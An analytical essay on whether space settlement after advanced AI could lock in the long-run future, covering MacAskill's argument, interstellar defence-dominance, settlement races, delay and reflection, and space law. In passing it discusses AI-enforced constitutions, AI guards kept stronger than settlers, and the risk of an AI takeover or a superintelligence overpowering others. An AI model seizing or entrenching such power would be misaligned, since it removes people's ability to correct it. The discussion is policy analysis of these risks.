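Most of what people do today will probably make no difference in a million years. Some philosophers conclude that anyone who cares about the far future should concentrate on preventing human extinction, because the effects of everything else will eventually "wash out". MacAskill disputes this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks several events this century could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts, and the settlement of space is one of them. His argument about space comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

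1. People could build AI that preserves a set of goals indefinitely and enforces them.
2. After advanced AI arrives, settlement could spread quickly, so whoever had the most power at that time could claim most of the star systems.
3. Star systems may be defence-dominant, in which case the first owners could keep them.
4. The first allocation of star systems, and the values of the people or AIs who received them, could therefore last.

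Lock-in in this sense can happen even if things keep changing. If either the United States or China could come to dominate the world, the winner's government might change many times afterwards, but the range of likely futures would still have narrowed when one of them won.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. If this century's events shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction, the variance would fall by a third, to about 1,660. People in 2100 could then predict the outcome correctly about 79% of the time, up from 50% today. The expected variance would fall by the same amount if this century had a one-in-three chance of deciding everything and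 a two-in-three chance of deciding nothing.

He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or an AI takeover. The number is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it depends heavily on how soon AI transforms the world. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

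He also thinks extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances were even, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who settled the region, as other kinds of lock-in do.

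### Whether AI could keep goals fixed across light-years

MacAskill suggests that a government could make a constitution last by training an AI to understand and enforce it, then building every police and military robot to obey that AI. The government would store copies of the AI in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, an original copy would check that they still had the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court had to interpret the Constitution.

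Accurate copying would be easier than consistent interpretation. A computer can check a file against a short fingerprint of the original, and a random error has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving a 256-bit fingerprint unchanged. Even with some 10²¹ stars in reach, this check would almost certainly catch every random copying error. But an AI at another star would face questions its designers never thought of, and two identical copies with different experiences might answer them differently.

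The settlers might change even if the AI didn't. MacAskill describes several ways to prevent this. Rulers could live indefinitely, people could edit their own minds so that they never doubted a belief, and parents or governments could choose what the next generation valued. A dictator could use this last method to make subjects loyal from birth, and would then have no need to spy on them.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) starts from the opposite worry, that distant settlements would drift too much. With billions of galaxies settled, some settlement would eventually create enormous suffering or endanger the others, and its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. Like one of Stone's critics, the essay proposes sending AI guards with the settlers, an idea that also appears in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Each probe would carry a superintelligent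 guard that was always stronger than the settlers. The guard would enforce a short set of rules and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board, but otherwise let the settlers govern themselves.

Such guards would themselves lock in part of the future, as the essay acknowledges. If they all had the same design, one flaw could ruin every settlement. Using different designs would spread the risk but make it more likely that at least one fails. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, a single design would have a 1% chance of failing everywhere, while a set of 100 designs would have a 63% chance of including at least one with a flaw.

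A settlement's values would probably drift from its founders' values if nobody prevented it, but an AI with the power and instructions to limit the drift would probably keep it small. How long the founders' values lasted would therefore depend partly on what the founders chose to send.

A government could start without a perfect method of keeping power. MacAskill imagines one that can secure its power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But each stage would have to be safer than the last. If every stage had a 10% chance of failing, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, which would last about 10,000 years in total.

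### What a launch would decide

MacAskill's second premise depends on how soon anyone could build the industry to power the probes, since a finished swarm could collect the energy within hours. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a swarm capturing 1% of sunlight comes 56 years after advanced AI. That would be soon enough for MacAskill's argument if the same people, or the institutions they built, were still in power.

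Launching probes might decide less than it seems to, because they could receive their instructions later. MacAskill suggests that they could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for further instructions. Messages travel faster than probes, so after launching a probe to the Andromeda galaxy at 99% of light speed, people could think for about 25,000 years about what to do there and their instructions would still arrive first. For the nearest star beyond the Sun, they would have only about 15 days, although the probe could wait there for instructions.

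This would leave the purpose of settlement open, but who gets to choose it might already be fixed. If a probe obeyed one company's encryption key, that company would control the decision for as long as it kept the key, however long everyone else debated.

### Would defence win between the stars?

MacAskill treats defence-dominance as a possibility but doesn't argue for it in detail. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a detailed case for it in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side controls its whole galaxy and has already invented every useful technology. Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy than the defender and would probably lose more than it could gain.

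Lasers would be the most frightening weapon because they give no warning. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, explaining Millidge's analysis in a 2026 video, puts the combined power of a galaxy's lasers at 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the lasers would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. But five million years would pass between observing a target and hitting it. The beam could therefore hit a planet on a predictable orbit but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

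Projectiles travelling near the speed of light could steer towards moving targets, but the defender would have time to see them coming. If a projectile travels a distance *d* at speed *v*, light from its launch arrives first, and the longest possible warning is:

warning = *d* ÷ *v* − *d* ÷ *c*

A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender wouldn't have to destroy the projectile, only push it off course. A one-tonne projectile at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. Making it miss an Earth-sized planet from ten light-days away would take about 5 × 10¹² joules of laser light from the side, or 25 million times less. The defender's actual advantage would be smaller, because some of the light would miss and the projectile could steer back.

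Invading ships would also have to slow down, which would make them easier to detect. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that a ship braking with a rocket has to aim its exhaust at the defenders. Braking with a magnetic sail would also give off radiation that the defenders could see. A large fleet might be visible for thousands of years before it arrived.

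These arguments concern war between galaxies, but the earliest settlements would be at neighbouring stars, where defenders would have much less time. From 4.2 light-years away, a projectile at 90% of light speed would give less than six months' warning, and one at 99% about 15 days. A laser operator's information would be about eight and a half years out of date when the beam arrived, compared with five million years between galaxies. A small habitat could still dodge the beam, since accelerating at a millionth of Earth's gravity would move it about 350 million kilometres in those eight and a half years. Collectors around a star would be easier to hit if they stayed on regular orbits.

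A new settlement would also be small. Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory landed at the nearest star and doubled in mass every year, while a rival controlled a large swarm around the Sun. If the rival launched a projectile at 90% of light speed as soon as it saw the landing, the projectile would hit about nine years after the landing, when the settlement weighed less than 50,000 tonnes. Millidge's conclusion assumes that both sides are about equally strong and well prepared, and he accepts that a young civilisation could be very vulnerable to a first strike.

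Near Earth, attackers may already have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, mobility and tracking favour them today. The balance could therefore change with distance, and nobody knows how far from Earth defenders would begin to have the advantage.

Viewers of Wiblin's video raised other doubts. One asked whether an attacker with far more industry could overwhelm the defences by sheer numbers, and suggested that a light sail would be harder to spot than a rocket. Another thought the analysis assumed that an extremely advanced civilisation would have little more than the lasers, bullets and rockets of the 2020s. Better intelligence might also matter more than energy. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* said they would be scared to control a Dyson swarm if they had only ordinary advanced AI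 and there were a superintelligence on Earth.

Even an unconquerable star system might not stay with its first legal owner. *On owning galaxies* ridicules the idea that people will one day exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies, faulting it for assuming that property rights will survive superintelligence. One commenter replied that they might survive if AI kept following its developer's specification, as it largely does now. Much would then depend on who wrote the specification.

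Defenders would probably win a war between mature, well-prepared galaxies, but a settlement is much less likely to be able to defend itself in its first few decades. The lasting owner of a nearby star may therefore be whoever was strongest in the solar system, rather than whoever reached the star first.

### Whether the fastest settlers would win, whatever they valued

Even if settlers could never conquer an occupied system, they could still reach empty ones first. Robin Hanson called the resulting problem "burning the cosmic commons". In his model, colonists who use more of the resources they find to launch the next wave send faster ships or more of them. After many waves, these colonists dominate the frontier, even if they leave little behind.

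Over long distances, speed matters more than a head start. Suppose careful settlers launch probes at 99% of light speed, and impatient rivals follow ten years later at 99.9%. The rivals overtake them after about 1,100 light-years, roughly a hundredth of the Milky Way's width, and are first to reach everything farther away. To reach Andromeda first, the careful settlers would need a head start of nearly 23,000 years. The rivals' probes need only about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram. Launching first would therefore secure distant galaxies only for someone who could also stop others from launching faster probes.

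The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* In the first, everybody burns resources to go faster but would prefer to slow down, so an agreement could solve the problem. In the second, some settlers want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would have no reason to sign an agreement, because they want the consumption that the others regard as waste.

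Carlsmith explains why this could give bad values an advantage. Someone who wants a happy galaxy and a machine that wants a galaxy of paperclips can follow the same plan until they have the resources, so neither has to fall behind. Unlike the locusts, though, both would be reluctant to burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Settlers with good values might also spend resources protecting fragile humans, take time to check that their values hadn't drifted, or refuse to lie.

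It isn't clear how much speed the locusts could gain by using more energy. The nightwatchman essay calls the scale of this waste "pretty unclear", and nothing can exceed the speed of light. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of that speed takes more than three times as much energy and shortens the trip to Andromeda by less than 0.1%, or about 2,250 years. That lead would still be enough to win a race. Faster probes would also suffer more damage from dust, which might set a practical speed limit that everyone could reach.

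One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought space combat was about 80% likely to favour defenders, and so estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. That estimate seems to leave out empty star systems, which locusts could take without a fight. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

A future full of locusts might not be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. Carlsmith thinks such a future could still be very bad, and that the best futures would require limits on competition. Somebody would have to decide which kinds of minds nobody may create, and keep enforcing that decision. That would also be a form of lock-in, and Carlsmith finds it frightening.

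Natural selection weakens the last step of MacAskill's argument. A reader of his summary asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would evolve as life on Earth did. Defence-dominance would let slower settlers keep their own star systems, but it wouldn't stop the fastest from taking the rest. The future could still become predictable without reflecting what the first owners wanted. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses this sort of outcome, in which competition between digital minds or rapid space settlement leads to a world nobody chose.

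### Whether trade could soften an unequal start

Trade would help most when groups wanted different resources. Suppose one group owned 99% of the star systems and wanted as many happy people as possible, while another owned 1% and mainly wanted the stars nearest Earth left untouched. The second group could trade its distant systems for nearby ones, and both would be better off. But if the second group instead wanted a huge population of a kind the first didn't value, both would need the same energy, and trade would do little for either.

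The starting shares would also determine how much each side could buy. MacAskill expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the initial one, even if owners later sell some systems or give them away. Anyone who started with nothing could rely only on gifts. Trade might make ownership more unequal if poor people sold their claims early, as many Russians did in the 1990s with their vouchers for shares in state companies.

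Distance also makes it hard to check whether a trading partner has kept a bargain. In an example from Forethought's nightwatchman essay, Earl on Earth runs computers that create pleasure, which Andy in Andromeda values. In return, Andy promises to run copies of Earl. From a distance, the two kinds of computing might look the same. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he might learn that Andy had cheated only after keeping his own side of the deal for two million years. A guard that both trusted could check locally, but they would have to install it while they could still inspect each other. Such trades would be easiest to agree on while everyone still lived around the Sun.

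### How the order of events changes the outcome

The table compares the four possible orders. It assumes that nobody has already used AI to fix the future on Earth.

| Order | Who decides | Time to reflect | Diversity of settlers | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | Whoever leads in AI, perhaps a few governments or companies | Years or a few decades, and less in a race | Low, since most would be machines from a few developers | Little after launch, unless the probes accept new orders |
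| Long gap | Later governments, including people not yet born | A century or more | Potentially high, if rivals catch up and people can travel | Most decisions about space, until the first launches |
| Space first | Whoever pays for the early settlements, and later the settlers | Decades before advanced AI, but perhaps little after it | Moderate or high, if several countries send people | A good deal, while settlements stay within the solar system |
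| No expansion | Whoever governs Earth | No deadline from space | None | The decision to stay, until a catastrophe makes leaving impossible |

Settlers could still be diverse after a short gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion if several countries had agreed beforehand to divide the star systems. A long gap would not guarantee diversity or good decisions, because one country could use the time to outgrow the others.

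If people settled space before advanced AI arrived, Mars might have its own government by then. Its people could refuse to join a plan made on Earth, but a much more capable AI on Earth could overpower or persuade them. Early settlement would also set precedents that might outlast their purpose. Governments might apply rules written for a few lunar mines to whole star systems because those rules already existed.

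### If AI fixes the future before any ship leaves

Most of the methods for fixing the long-run future in MacAskill's essay would work on Earth. A world government could adopt an AI-enforced constitution, or two rival powers could build armies that obeyed a permanent treaty. If either happened five years after advanced AI arrived, it would matter much less whether the first probe left in year 10 or year 110, because the probe would carry the same constitution or treaty.

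The timing of expansion would still matter if only one country had fixed its own future. Its constitution would shape the long run only if the country kept a stable share of world power, which it could lose to a rival that took most of the Sun's energy. A single catastrophe could also destroy a regime limited to Earth more easily than one with settlements elsewhere.

A longer gap therefore gives people more time to think about space, but also more time for a government or an AI to end the debate by making its rule on Earth permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this happening is 2% a year. The probability that nobody had done this would be about 55% after 30 years and only 13% after 100 years. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the probability after 100 years would be about 90%.

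## Whether to delay expansion, and what rules could do

Delaying space settlement wastes resources, because stars are burning fuel that nobody uses and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain took 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time. With lives of about a century, each second of delay would lose roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would be more than 10¹³ potential lives a second.

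Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny share of their resources, while extinction would lose all of them. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the resources would last a billion years, for example, ten million years is 1% of that time.

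Bostrom's conclusion depends on valuing all future lives, whenever they are lived. Some people think we owe more to those who are alive now or will exist anyway. On that view, slow progress is a serious harm because living people may die of old age before they can benefit, and Bostrom accepts that speed and safety then have to be balanced. But this is mainly an argument for better medicine. If advanced AI could extend people's lives, the research could be done on Earth, and a government could allow it while postponing interstellar probes.

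### How much of the universe a delay would lose

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. He estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies, twice MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure. Because the universe is expanding, the region's radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

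share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion)

This is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The first two rows of the table apply his annual rate, and the others give his own figures for longer delays.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
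| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

A century's delay would lose about 300 galaxies. But the delay would be worth it if it raised the chance of success, or the value of what people did with each galaxy, by even one part in 50 million. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

Stars in the galaxies that stay within reach would also burn fuel during the delay. Ord thinks this may hardly matter, because stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light, so for a civilisation that mastered this, the lost starlight would be a small fraction of the energy available.

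These figures assume that dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, stays constant. Measurements are consistent with this but don't rule out other possibilities. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart, and a civilisation would have less time than Ord's table shows. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach, and a civilisation would lose even less by waiting.

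The larger danger of waiting is that something could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, and settling other stars would remove that risk. Waiting a century would then reduce the expected value of the future by nearly 10%, almost five million times the loss from receding galaxies. The real loss is probably much smaller, since settlement offers little protection from hostile AI, but it could still be far larger than the loss of a few hundred galaxies.

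### When a later ship arrives first

Waiting for a faster spacecraft can also mean arriving sooner. But travellers who always expect a faster ship may never leave, which Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called an "incentive trap". He showed that if speeds grow steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival. Travellers who left earlier would arrive later because their ships were slower, and those who left afterwards would not gain enough speed to make up for the wait.

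For a trip of six light-years with speeds growing by 1.4% a year, Kennedy found that the best time to leave was in about 635 years, when the journey would take 145 years, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, reports the total for Kennedy's example as 712 years instead of 780, so the exact date shouldn't be taken too seriously. Heller writes the total time as:

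total time = *t* + *τ*₀ ÷ 2^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the number of years spent waiting, *τ*₀ is how long the trip would take today, and *h* is the doubling time for speed. Waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival once the trip takes less than about 1.44 doubling times. Between an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1, top speeds doubled about every 15 years, which puts that threshold at about 22 years. If the trip would take 100 years today, travelers would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and then making the trip in 22.

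Advanced AI could make probe speeds grow much faster for a while. If they doubled every year, then by the formula it would be best to wait until the trip took 1.4 years, which is less time than light takes to reach even the nearest star. In practice, people would wait until their probes were so close to light speed that further improvements saved almost no time.

Faster probes could also reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that the distance a craft can reach is proportional to its average speed, so the number of galaxies within range rises with the cube of the speed. Raising the speed from 50% of light speed to nearly 100% would put about eight times as many galaxies in range. Even if reaching that speed took 10,000 years of research, the delay would put only one galaxy in 500,000 out of reach.

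Kennedy warned against waiting for a breakthrough, arguing in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams that one discovery was unlikely to change the overall growth rate much. That advice is sensible when progress is steady but much less convincing just after advanced AI arrives, when researchers might reasonably expect several breakthroughs within a few years.

The wait calculation gives a reason to delay expansion until engines improve, but not to delay it for moral debate. It could even start a race, since everyone with similar technology would calculate about the same departure date. Kennedy (2013) expected this to split societies into competing groups, because only the first arrivals could be sure of a return on their investment.

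### The case for a long reflection, and against it

Ord and MacAskill have both argued for a long reflection before interstellar settlement. Ordinary life would continue while people debated questions such as whether digital minds matter as much as humans, how to divide the stars, and whether to leave some of them untouched.

The astronomical figures strongly support delaying expansion for debate if the debate does any good. Suppose a decision made today had a 50% chance of leading to a good future, and a century of debate raised this to 51%. The expected value of the future would rise by 2%, about a million times the share of galaxies lost by waiting.

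People alive during a period of reflection would lose almost nothing from a ban on interstellar launches, since they could not use another star's energy for years anyway. They would lose much more if the rules also limited industry around the Sun. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed resources in space could lower the ceiling on industrial growth about a billionfold. But banning only interstellar launches would leave countries free to compete for the Sun's energy, and a country that won most of it might later ignore the ban.

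Any ban would have to apply to everyone, because one successful self-replicating probe could start settling the galaxy. Suppose 1,000 governments, companies and wealthy individuals could launch one, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one launched within a century would be about 63%. The first launchers might be too large to hide, but enforcement would become harder as the technology got cheaper.

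A ban could also reward whoever broke it. If everyone else kept waiting, a defector could keep claiming stars. A quick response with faster probes would greatly reduce the reward. For example, if a defector launched probes at half the speed of light and others responded ten years later with probes at 99% of light speed, the faster probes would overtake the defector's after about ten light-years, so the defector would reach only the ten or so nearest star systems first. However, the others would need to notice the launch and have faster probes ready, and responding might end the reflection they were trying to protect.

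The most worrying objection is that whoever enforced the ban might become a permanent ruler. An organisation that could stop every launch on Earth and throughout the solar system would have enormous power, and it could always claim that humanity needed more time to think. If it had a 0.5% chance each year of making its rule permanent, the risk would be about 14% over 30 years and 39% over a century. Sharing the job among several rival governments would make a takeover harder but would also give each of them a chance to cheat.

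Delaying expansion for a few decades to reflect is therefore much easier to defend than delaying it for 10,000 years, even though either delay would lose a negligible share of the universe. The right length depends on how much people would learn and how safely they could enforce it.

### What the law allows now

The main space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II prohibits countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or by any other means. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. An American company therefore can't avoid the treaty just by being private, and the United States can't grant it ownership of the Moon.

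It is less clear whether a company can own what it digs up. Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing in international waters, where nobody owns the sea but a crew can own its catch. Opponents reply that the treaty rules out appropriation by use, and that taking all the useful material from an asteroid is hard to distinguish from taking the asteroid.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, but it disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have since passed laws that recognise similar rights, according to the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*. NASA has also bought small amounts of lunar soil to help establish a legal precedent.

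The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, support the same interpretation. Their signatories agree that extracting resources does not in itself count as national appropriation. The accords are not binding, but more than 60 countries have signed them. China and Russia have not signed, and are building support for their own lunar research station. The Belfer Center reports that Thailand and Senegal have joined both the accords and the station project, and that a United Nations working group is debating whether space resources need a wider agreement.

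The Moon Agreement of 1979, a stricter treaty, treats lunar resources as "the common heritage of mankind". It is in force, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

None of these rules was designed for an industrial explosion. If a company may own anything it extracts, it could in principle take Mercury apart and own all the metal without claiming the planet. A Dyson swarm might violate the ban on appropriation by occupation, but its owner could argue that each collector was only using an orbit, as satellites do now. The treaty has no court to settle such disputes, and a country can leave it with one year's notice.

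### Limits that would begin later

MacAskill suggests agreeing now on limits that would take effect only if a particular event occurred. That event might be the start of an intelligence explosion, or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. The limits could ban certain uses of space resources, cap the amount a country may take, or require international approval.

Such conditional limits might be easier to negotiate than immediate ones. MacAskill presumes that most negotiators think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. Anyone who thinks this should expect to give up very little by agreeing to a conditional limit, because it would probably never take effect.

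The trigger would need a careful definition. The Belfer Center cites a McKinsey estimate that the space economy could reach nearly $1.8 trillion by 2035. That is roughly 1.5% of present world output, but much of the growth would come from broadband, launch and data services. An agreement that used this broad measure of the space economy might start limiting lunar factories before any existed. A better measure would count only what industry produced off Earth from local materials.

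A 1% trigger would also leave limited time to act. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, the space economy would match it in less than seven years by doubling every year, or in about seven months by doubling every month. Governments would need inspectors and penalties ready before the trigger was reached.

An intelligence explosion would give an earlier warning, but countries could disagree about whether one had begun, and a developer might hide it. It would be safer to use both triggers, so that limits would start when either event occurred.

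MacAskill's proposal for interstellar travel is simpler. New space laws could include a clause that required international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or ownership of anything there, or one that permitted only missions that inspectors had confirmed were scientific. He thinks such a clause might pass without much resistance, since almost nobody plans to launch an interstellar mission soon.

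Inspectors could easily have approved Voyager 1. Their job would be harder if a replicator could weigh 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, because someone could hide one inside a scientific probe. They would have to examine each craft before launch and watch it until it was too far away for anyone to add cargo.

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests that governments establish that simply seizing resources in the solar system violates the Outer Space Treaty. In case the resources become so valuable that the treaty fails, he also proposes working out in advance a fairer way to allocate them. Preparing a replacement could make it easier for countries to abandon the treaty, but if the treaty failed with nothing ready, whoever could take the most would have the advantage.

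### Agreements that expire

Permanent rules for space could themselves cause lock-in if people adopted them before understanding the choices. MacAskill therefore wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless governments renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries joined under interim agreements and after five years began negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. He argues that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

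Sharing control of space resources may be harder. A communications network becomes more useful as more countries join, so the United States had a reason to share control of Intelsat. A country with self-copying factories might not need partners to collect the Sun's energy.

The length of an agreement also matters more when technology is changing quickly. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, off-Earth industry reaches a million tonnes 25 years after advanced AI. A 20-year agreement signed when advanced AI arrived would expire five years before industry reached that scale. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, so that governments would review it sooner if AI was changing the world quickly. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, computation that would take 20 years at today's rate would take about three.

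Negotiators would also have to decide what happens if countries can't agree on a renewal. If the limits end, a country that expects to win a race can block the renewal and start building. If they continue until everyone accepts a replacement, a temporary agreement could become permanent. One compromise would let limits on industry within the solar system expire but keep the ban on interstellar launches until countries agreed on a replacement, since delaying launches longer would lose so little.

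### Would early rules survive advanced AI?

A common objection is that rules written now will hardly matter once advanced AI arrives. If AI destroys humanity, nobody will be left to follow them. If people keep control of superintelligence, they can ask it for much better rules than today's lawyers could write. In either case, the objection goes, researchers would do more good by making AI safe.

Moorhouse accepts much of this argument. He is less enthusiastic about long-term space governance than about AI safety and AI governance, and sees little value in speeding up space technology. But he points out that if advanced AI would make all early work on space rules useless, the same reasoning would seem to apply to most attempts to improve governments or people's values. He thinks there is a low but not quite zero chance that it would make a difference if people agreed, before advanced AI arrived,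 that they should not start settling space immediately afterward.

The case for making rules early is stronger if there is a plausible way for them to last. Merely having some chance of success is a weak reason to try, since almost any project has that. The Outer Space Treaty was written when only governments could reach space, but it still influences law now that private companies can too. Congress disclaimed sovereignty over celestial bodies in the 2015 act partly because the treaty prohibits countries from claiming it. But the treaty has never had to stop a powerful country from taking something enormously valuable. The United States left another Cold War agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

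Advice from a superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily replace early rules either. The AI could explain how to divide the Sun's energy fairly, but the country that controlled the AI might not want a fair division. A rule that other countries already accepted would at least make a seizure of that energy easier to recognise and oppose. One critic who raised the objection agreed that getting people to care about others might need preparation, even if AI could solve the technical problems.

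### Why a short gap makes early work more valuable

If a century separated advanced AI from space expansion, most of this work could wait. Later governments would know which technologies worked and could use AI to help negotiate. Rules written now would also have a long time to fail. A rule with a 3% chance of being abandoned each year would have about a 4% chance of lasting 105 years, compared with a 63% chance of lasting 15.

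If advanced AI arrived in five years and large-scale expansion followed ten years later, a rule made today would need to last only 15 years. Governments would also have little time to write rules from scratch after advanced AI arrived. Intelsat took nine years to move from interim to permanent agreements, while in the fast case off-Earth industry reaches a million tonnes within eight years.

A short gap could also make rules easier to break, because a country whose industry doubled every month could gain a large lead before others responded. That is a reason to start with rules that governments can verify before launch, for example by inspecting spacecraft and counting the equipment bound for the Moon. It is also a reason to define soon what counts as seizing resources, while the United States and China are still uncertain which of them would benefit more from having no definition.

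Early work can begin without a treaty. MacAskill suggests explaining the possibility of rapid expansion to experts in space law, promoting rules for small mines that would still make sense for much larger ones, and starting a public debate about what a fair policy would be. These steps take few resources and would still be useful if expansion took a century. A strict limit on lunar industry would be harder to justify now, since it could stop harmless experiments and would do little to restrain a country that later developed much better AI.
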